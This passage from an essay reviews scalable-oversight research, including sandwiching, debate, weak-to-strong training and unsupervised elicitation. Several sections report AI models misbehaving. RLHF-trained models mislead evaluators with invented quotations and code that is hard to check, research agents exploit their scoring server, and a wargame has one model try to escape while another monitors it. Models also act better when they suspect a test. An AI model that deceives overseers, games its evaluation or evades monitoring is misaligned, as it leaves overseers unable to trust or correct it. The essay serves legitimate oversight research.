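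Zhong and colleagues did not test whether retraining Codex on the students' choices would improve it. The method also covers only what a query returns, so it can't be used to judge whether the code is fast or readable. It works only because a computer can run a query on made-up data and a layperson can say what the result should be. Two pieces of medical advice can't be compared this way, because there is no way to run them on a small made-up case and see which one works.

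### Judging a book in pieces

OpenAI had already trained a model on judgments from people who had not fully read the work they were judging. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2021) describes how OpenAI taught GPT-3 to summarise novels and other whole books. The project came from the alignment team that Christiano helped to manage, and it used the decomposition he had proposed in 2018.

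A program cuts the book into sections, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins groups of these summaries, and the model summarises each group, until a single summary is left. At each level the researchers trained the model on labellers' demonstrations and comparisons, much as OpenAI had done with Reddit posts. A labeller judging a higher-level summary had to read only the summaries below it. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

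Their model could produce plausible summaries of books hundreds of thousands of words long. For about 5% of books, its summaries were as good as ones written by people. The rest often left out important details or missed the wider context. The researchers give the example of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best human-written summary starts with his upbringing in Hawaii and his mother's influence, and covers his marriage. The model's best one begins with him winning the presidency.

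Splitting the book probably causes some of these omissions. An incident in chapter 2 may seem trivial until chapter 30, so a reasonable summary of chapter 2 leaves it out. At chapter 30, the model can refer to summaries of earlier sections, but they don't include the incident. A labeller who sees only those summaries cannot tell that anything is missing. Wentworth's doubt about splitting problems up therefore applies even to a novel, which is easier to split than most tasks because it is already in order and every part needs the same kind of work.

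Wu and colleagues trained a model on judgments that people had made with help, which the question-answering and coding trials did not do. But their labellers lacked only time. Any of them could have read the book and judged the summary properly, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would not understand the material however long they spent on it.

### Criticism written by the model

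Cotra had also suggested that one model could help people evaluate another. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the model describes the setting of a story about a king called Steve as a medieval kingdom. The criticism is that the story takes place in a video game, Minecraft.

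The researchers asked labellers to list everything wrong with a summary, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Labellers who also saw up to eight criticisms from the model found about 50% more faults. Labellers without this help found something wrong with 54% of the summaries the model had written, and labellers with it found something wrong with 78%.

The labellers might have made more complaints simply because they accepted bad criticisms. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a fault that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted fault 27% of the time by themselves and 45% of the time with help (each ±5 points). The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't. So labellers found more real faults with help, and the quality of the criticism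 did not noticeably fall.

That is one of the clearer benefits in any of these trials, though labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted faults. The test was also limited, because the labellers could have checked everything against the text in front of them. A layperson reading a criticism of medical advice may not know whether the criticism is correct.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the models could often tell that an answer was flawed without producing a criticism that identified the flaw, and the researchers saw no clear sign that this gap shrank as models grew. A model assisting an overseer may therefore leave out the flaw the overseer most needs to know about.

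### How the trials differ from the original design

Each of these teams relaxed Cotra's rules in a different way.

| Trial | What the overseers lacked | Expert material they or the model used during the trial | Model trained on their judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Knowledge (MMLU) or time (QuALITY) | Correct answers, shown after each question | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, first trial | Knowledge | None | No |
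| Recchia and colleagues, second trial | Knowledge | Anything on the web | Only in a side experiment |
| Zhong and colleagues | Ability to read SQL | Expert-written queries in each prompt | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Time | None | Yes |
| Saunders and colleagues | Very little | None | No |

In a side experiment, Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two best participants in their web-only group. They then had the model write similar records for new questions and use them to choose answers. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

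None of the six trials combines overseers who lack expertise, a ban on expert material and a model that successfully learns from the overseers' judgments. The trials therefore can't confirm or refute Wentworth's prediction that nobody would find a general solution without major conceptual progress. The students' success with SQL is the best evidence against this prediction, but it relies on a feature of computer programs that most other fields lack.

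Most of the teams had practical reasons for not retraining the model. Bowman and colleagues argued that success without retraining would be nearly as strong a result as success with it, because researchers could later train the model on the answers people reached with its help. That seems too optimistic, since training on people's judgments also changes the model outputs they have to judge.

### Training that makes people worse judges

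Wentworth had warned in 2021 that a model trained on human approval would learn to produce work that only looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect using ordinary training methods in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs to solve puzzles. The researchers asked people to judge work that each model had produced before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

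To judge answers about the stories, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. To judge the programs, they recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of them had help from another model. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether what people approved was actually correct.

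| | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong work that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved of the models' work more often after training, but the work was hardly any more correct. In the first row, people's accuracy in judging the work fell from slightly better than chance to clearly worse. They also became more likely to express high confidence in wrong work.

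The trained models' output shows how this happened. On the stories, the model selected or invented favourable quotations and built consistent arguments for false answers. On the puzzles, it wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. They often passed the students' simple tests but failed more demanding ones.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this stand-in because people in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests for each program. It agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), but it is still a guess about what training on people's real judgments would do. The models were also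 small and the evaluators were rushed, with only three minutes to check an argument about a 5,000-word story.

Even so, the results affect how to measure success in sandwiching. Cotra's comparison assumes that unaided non-experts provide a fairly stable baseline. If training a model on their feedback makes them worse at judging it, the baseline falls during training. A helper that people found useful before training may also stop being useful afterwards, because the model will have learned to avoid the faults the helper catches.

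Wen's programming students missed errors because they wrote simple tests. Zhong and colleagues' method, which searches for inputs on which several programs disagree, would probably expose many of those errors. But it can't find errors that all of a model's candidate programs share, so a model trained on the results would be rewarded for them. Nobody in these trials tested this by training a model against people who used the method.

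Wen and colleagues tested a way to catch misleading work without relying on the evaluators. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions, and had detected this almost perfectly by examining the model's internal activity. The same technique did no better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues had trained with ordinary RLHF.

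## Weak models as overseers, and models that pass the experts, 2023 to 2026

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so from 2023 several teams replaced the people with language models. A small or outdated model plays the non-expert overseer, and a larger one plays the more knowledgeable system. These experiments need little beyond computing time, and other researchers can repeat them with different pairs of models. Using models as overseers also makes it practical to train the stronger model on the weaker one's judgments, which most of the trials with people left out. However, these experiments can't show whether people make the same kinds of mistakes as small models.

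### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI noted that their design resembles sandwiching. Each comparison takes three training runs:

1. They fine-tune a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and many of its labels are wrong.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
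3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which takes the place of the expert standard.

In the share of the gap closed, the supervisor's own score is the baseline.

Cotra wanted to improve the non-experts' judgments, whereas Burns and colleagues left the weak supervisor's judgments poor and asked whether a capable student would do better than the labels it learned from. It might not, because training rewards the student for reproducing the labels, including their errors. They hoped it would because a large model has probably already learned the distinction the labels are meant to mark. For example, a model that can write complicated code presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate that this is what the model should report.

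The design is also less strict than Cotra's because the small model learned from correct answers. Expert knowledge therefore reached the student model, though only through a poor intermediary. The small model is more like a weak medical student than someone who has never studied medicine.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

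| Task | Share of the gap closed by plain training | Best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language: 22 datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence method: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess: finding the best move in a puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of intermediate models, which helped large students most |
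| Reward modelling: predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra next-token training on the replies, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The reward modelling result is the most discouraging, because RLHF depends on a reward model and this is the only fuzzy task of the three. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models. Larger students closed more of the gap on the language tasks but, with the same supervisor, less of it on chess. Extrapolating from the language tasks alone would therefore lead to overly optimistic predictions about chess.

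The confidence method adds a term to the student's training objective that pushes it towards its own best guess. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement false, but the student rates it as probably true. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", while the added term pushes it towards "true", so it can keep disagreeing when it is confident. With this term, students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The method helped little or did harm on some datasets, for instance when the two models were close in size.

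Students of much weaker supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse as they began to learn the supervisor's errors, even before they had seen all the examples once. When the researchers cheated by using the correct answers to stop training at the best moment, the share of the performance gap closed rose by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Consistent with this, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training the student for too long. Its proofs trace the student's errors mainly to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective. If the weak model's quality limits the result, Cotra's proposal to help overseers judge better is still worth pursuing.

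Burns and colleagues admit two differences from the real problem that probably make their results look too good. One is the pretraining leakage already described. In a small test of this, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, label pictures for a newer vision model that had never seen a human label. The newer model still did significantly better than AlexNet.

The other difference is how easily a student can imitate its supervisor. GPT-4's training gave it little incentive to learn the errors a much smaller model makes, and Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less. That trend could reverse with a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing, which may predict very well what a person would say.

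### Debates in front of a weaker judge

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the weak overseer some help. They described their work as a simplified form of sandwiching that used an answer key instead of experts and language models instead of non-experts, to save time and money. Rohin Shah, a co-author, had discussed Cotra's proposal with her in 2021.

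Their judges were language models that chose between two answers. In a debate, two copies of a stronger model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question that copy. The judges also answered alone. The researchers tested four judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each task. This took about five million calls to models, far more than would be possible in a trial with people.

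Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every task, but consultancy is as weak a baseline here as it was in the 2023 trial with people, so the comparison with judges answering alone is more informative. On tasks where only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When judges had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained slightly as a judge, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant gain.

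That result is disappointing for Cotra's purposes, because the tasks without a hidden article are closer to her proposal. An overseer without medical training can read everything the model has read and still not understand it.

Debate did have an advantage when the stronger model chose which side to argue. A consultant that chose freely picked the right answer on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, much as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' trial grew more confident in GPT-4's mistakes. In a debate, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Training on the judge's decisions in debates would therefore be less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes.

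Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to debate rather than training them to. RLHF had already made these models fairly honest, so they may have argued weakly for false answers. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters trained until they can't improve, so the experiment leaves open the main question of whether debate works with such debaters.

### How quickly oversight gets harder

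Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances of success fall as the gap in ability widens. They set models against each other in four games, in which one player, the guard, tries to catch or stop another, called Houdini. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the coding game, the guard inspects a program for a planted flaw. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it while another model monitors it. In debate, the guard is the judge.

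They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, which turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − guard's rating) / 400)).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers rated each model separately as guard and as Houdini, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In debate and the wargame, stronger models were clearly better at playing guard but hardly better at playing Houdini. In the coding game, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their flawed programs worked. The flaws that worked were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

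Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Coding | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The debate figure isn't reassuring, because a judge who guesses would score 50%. The other figures are low, though a guard acting at random would almost never win those games.

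These estimates already allow for bootstrapping, in which people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only about 51% of the time. In the researchers' calculations, several small steps usually beat one large one, except in games where Houdini has the advantage even when the two models are equally capable. Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping in practice, with a chain of intermediate models for chess. Elsewhere, it helped only a little with language and not at all with reward modelling.

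Engels and colleagues ran only single games between pairs of models, then projected the percentages from lines fitted to the ratings. The models were also acting on instructions, and a model told to role-play an escape may behave quite differently from one that tries to escape without being told to. Still, the results count against Cotra's assumption that methods proven in sandwiching would carry over to models better than any expert, at least if people rely on it for more than one small step.

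### Training without any overseer's labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, left out the weak labels that might mislead a strong student. Jiaxin Wen had also led the 2024 experiment in which RLHF made people worse judges, and co-author Collin Burns had moved from OpenAI.

Their method has a pretrained model label a set of examples by itself and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for the set of labels that scores highest on

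score = α × Σ log P(this label | its question and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts relative to the contradictions. Take four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Two of these must be true and two false. A model that has some concept of harmlessness will predict labels that favor honesty and correct code more easily than labels that favor honesty and cheating, so the sensible labels get the higher score. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can label every statement true, which is useless but makes every label perfectly predictable.

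The search starts with about eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that lower the score, especially early on.

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1%, trained on correct labels |
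| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0%, trained on correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5%, trained on people's labels |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5%, trained on correct labels |

Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true. They reran the experiment from a file with no correct labels, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

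The last row is the closest to what Cotra wanted. Five people who tried to guess the bloggers' gender were right only 60% of the time, and giving the model people's labels as examples failed to bring out its full ability. The model could do something its overseers could neither do well nor teach, and researchers got it to do so without the overseers' help. They chose the task to study hidden ability, not for its practical use. The result for helpful replies is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer there was the majority opinion of four people. The model predicted that majority better when it learned from its own labels than from single people's opinions, but this doesn't show that its judgment was better than people's.

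The result on misconceptions also bears on Abram Demski's 2021 question of whether a language model can tell true claims from claims that people merely make. The model tested, one of Meta's Llama models, evidently could do this for many popular misconceptions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Llama may have seen the benchmark during pretraining and Wen and colleagues had no way to check.

The researchers then trained a full assistant with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to 5,000 pairs of replies that the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained on the high-quality human labels Anthropic uses for its products. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so the comparison would have missed any flaw that model does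 not detect.

The method fails when nothing points the model to the concept people want. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and told the model only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. The same thing could happen with a more important concept. Labelling medical claims by whether they are true might be very coherent, but so might labelling them by whether most doctors would agree, and the score doesn't favour the truth where the two differ.

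*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this one work. It treats the preference for coherent answers as a preference for answers with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. This keeps a flexible model from fitting chance patterns in a small set of examples. The theory explains why the method can match training on correct labels, but it also suggests that the method might fail on a medical discovery nobody has written about. Familiar human ideas should have short descriptions under a model pretrained on human writing, but such a discovery may not.

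Wen and colleagues suggest that people still write the principles a model should follow and check that it has understood them, using the kinds of help that sandwiching is supposed to test.

### Models that do the research

By 2026 models were inventing methods of this kind. In April, Anthropic reported an experiment on weak supervision. Two of its researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods, and closed 23% of the gap between a small teacher model and a larger student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting idea, a forum shared with the others and access to a server that scored its results. In five more days, and 800 total hours of work, they closed 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

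This number is striking, but it calls for the same caution as any sandwiching experiment in which researchers see the experts' verdict many times. Agents that can submit results to a scoring server for 800 hours will find methods that suit that test. Anthropic wrote in the technical account that the agents exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results then vanished in production. The student model was also small, with four billion parameters.

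Anthropic concluded that the hard part of alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't overfit. That seems right, and it is the difficulty Cotra started with. The agents could progress quickly because somebody already had the correct answers. On a task where nobody has them, people would have to judge whether the agents' method works, and they would be non-experts overseeing a fuzzy task.

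Anthropic presented *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) in August as building on the same idea. The report describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train other models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round the rules. The agents' fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best of these fixes beat ideas from 28 human researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety.

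The contest was somewhat uneven, since each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it in light of the results. The main restriction, also stated in the title, is that these are faults researchers already know how to measure. Such agents would have nothing to work on if a model hid a fault from every available test.

### When physicians stop improving the answers

All the experiments so far rely on a person or system that reliably knows better than the model. Such a person or system is becoming harder to find for health advice, Cotra's original example.

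*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and for each one physicians wrote criteria that a good reply should meet. The researchers also asked physicians to write the best replies they could. On average, physicians who started from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, while those who started from replies by the April 2025 models did not.

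If physicians can't improve a model's answers, fine-tuning the model on their answers no longer gives it better examples to learn from, and sandwiching lacks experts who outperform the model, at least for written replies to this kind of question. But physicians still wrote the criteria that decided which replies were better. HealthBench is therefore evidence that models write better replies than physicians can, but it doesn't show that physicians can't recognise a better reply. A sandwiching experiment could still have physicians judge a model's replies, even when it can no longer use their own replies as training examples.

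It also tests only written replies. A physician who examines a patient can notice things the patient never typed, and good medical care involves more than answering written questions well.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people can know these proofs are valid without being better mathematicians than the model. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Mathematicians will have to read those, and readers less capable than the model are likely to miss subtle mistakes in long arguments.

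Lean gives part of mathematics a signal like the one in Go, which stays correct however good the player becomes. Medical advice has no equivalent. Even in mathematics, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is interesting remains a fuzzy question.

### What has become of Cotra's suggestions

Cotra had three ideas for checking a model that surpasses every expert. One was to give the same help to experts and non-experts and see whether their judgments converge. None of the trials described here did this with people, but Kenton and colleagues came close with models. They gave the same debates to judges of different ability. The more capable judges were generally still more accurate, so by Cotra's standard the help was not good enough.

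She also suggested comparing a model trained on aided judgments with one trained on how things turned out. The ceiling models in the weak-supervision experiments similarly learn from correct answers, but those answers were known from the start. None of these experiments waited for events to settle a question that nobody could answer at the time, which is the case that matters when no expert knows enough to provide the correct answers.

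Cotra's most speculative idea was for expert players to learn something new by examining the inner workings of a superhuman game program. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program Cotra had in mind, and chose positions that illustrated them. After studying these positions, four grandmasters found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a model stronger than they are. But the method falls far short of letting a doctor check the reasons behind a particular piece of advice, and AlphaZero's strength at chess had already proved that its moves were worth learning.

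### Yudkowsky's conditions and present models

Recent work makes it possible to check some of the conditions that Yudkowsky thought a sandwiching result might depend on.

He asked whether a method had been subjected to only a little optimisation. Burns and colleagues left that open, since they never trained a model against the reward models their weak supervisors produced. Wen and colleagues did train an assistant against theirs, for 250,000 episodes, and it held up when another reward model scored it. He also asked whether training and use looked alike. The August 2026 report has some evidence on that, since its fixes carried over to new tests and larger models. In both cases the researchers studied ordinary changes of setting, and none of them tested a world that the model itself had altered.

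His condition that the model can't predict what will convince people is more doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study doesn't show that models know what will fool a particular rater, or that they mislead their overseers. But any method in which a person listens to a model's arguments now has to work even when the model is more persuasive than the best human persuaders. The 2022 results are little help in judging whether such methods can do that, because participants questioned a much weaker chatbot.

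Since present systems have advanced rapidly at engineering and persuasion alike, Yudkowsky's hope for superhuman engineers that can't manipulate people looks weak.

The remaining condition was that the model does not anticipate the expert check. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models sometimes wrote in their private reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they did. Experiments that changed how often this thought appeared showed that it partly caused the better behavior.

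So some of the improvement may reflect models recognising a test, and the researchers couldn't say how much. Sandwiching experiments have the same weakness. Researchers could ignore it in 2021 because GPT-3 didn't detect that anyone was checking. Researchers running such an experiment now would need to make the answers that experts will see indistinguishable to the model from those they won't, then look in its reasoning for signs that it could tell them apart anyway.
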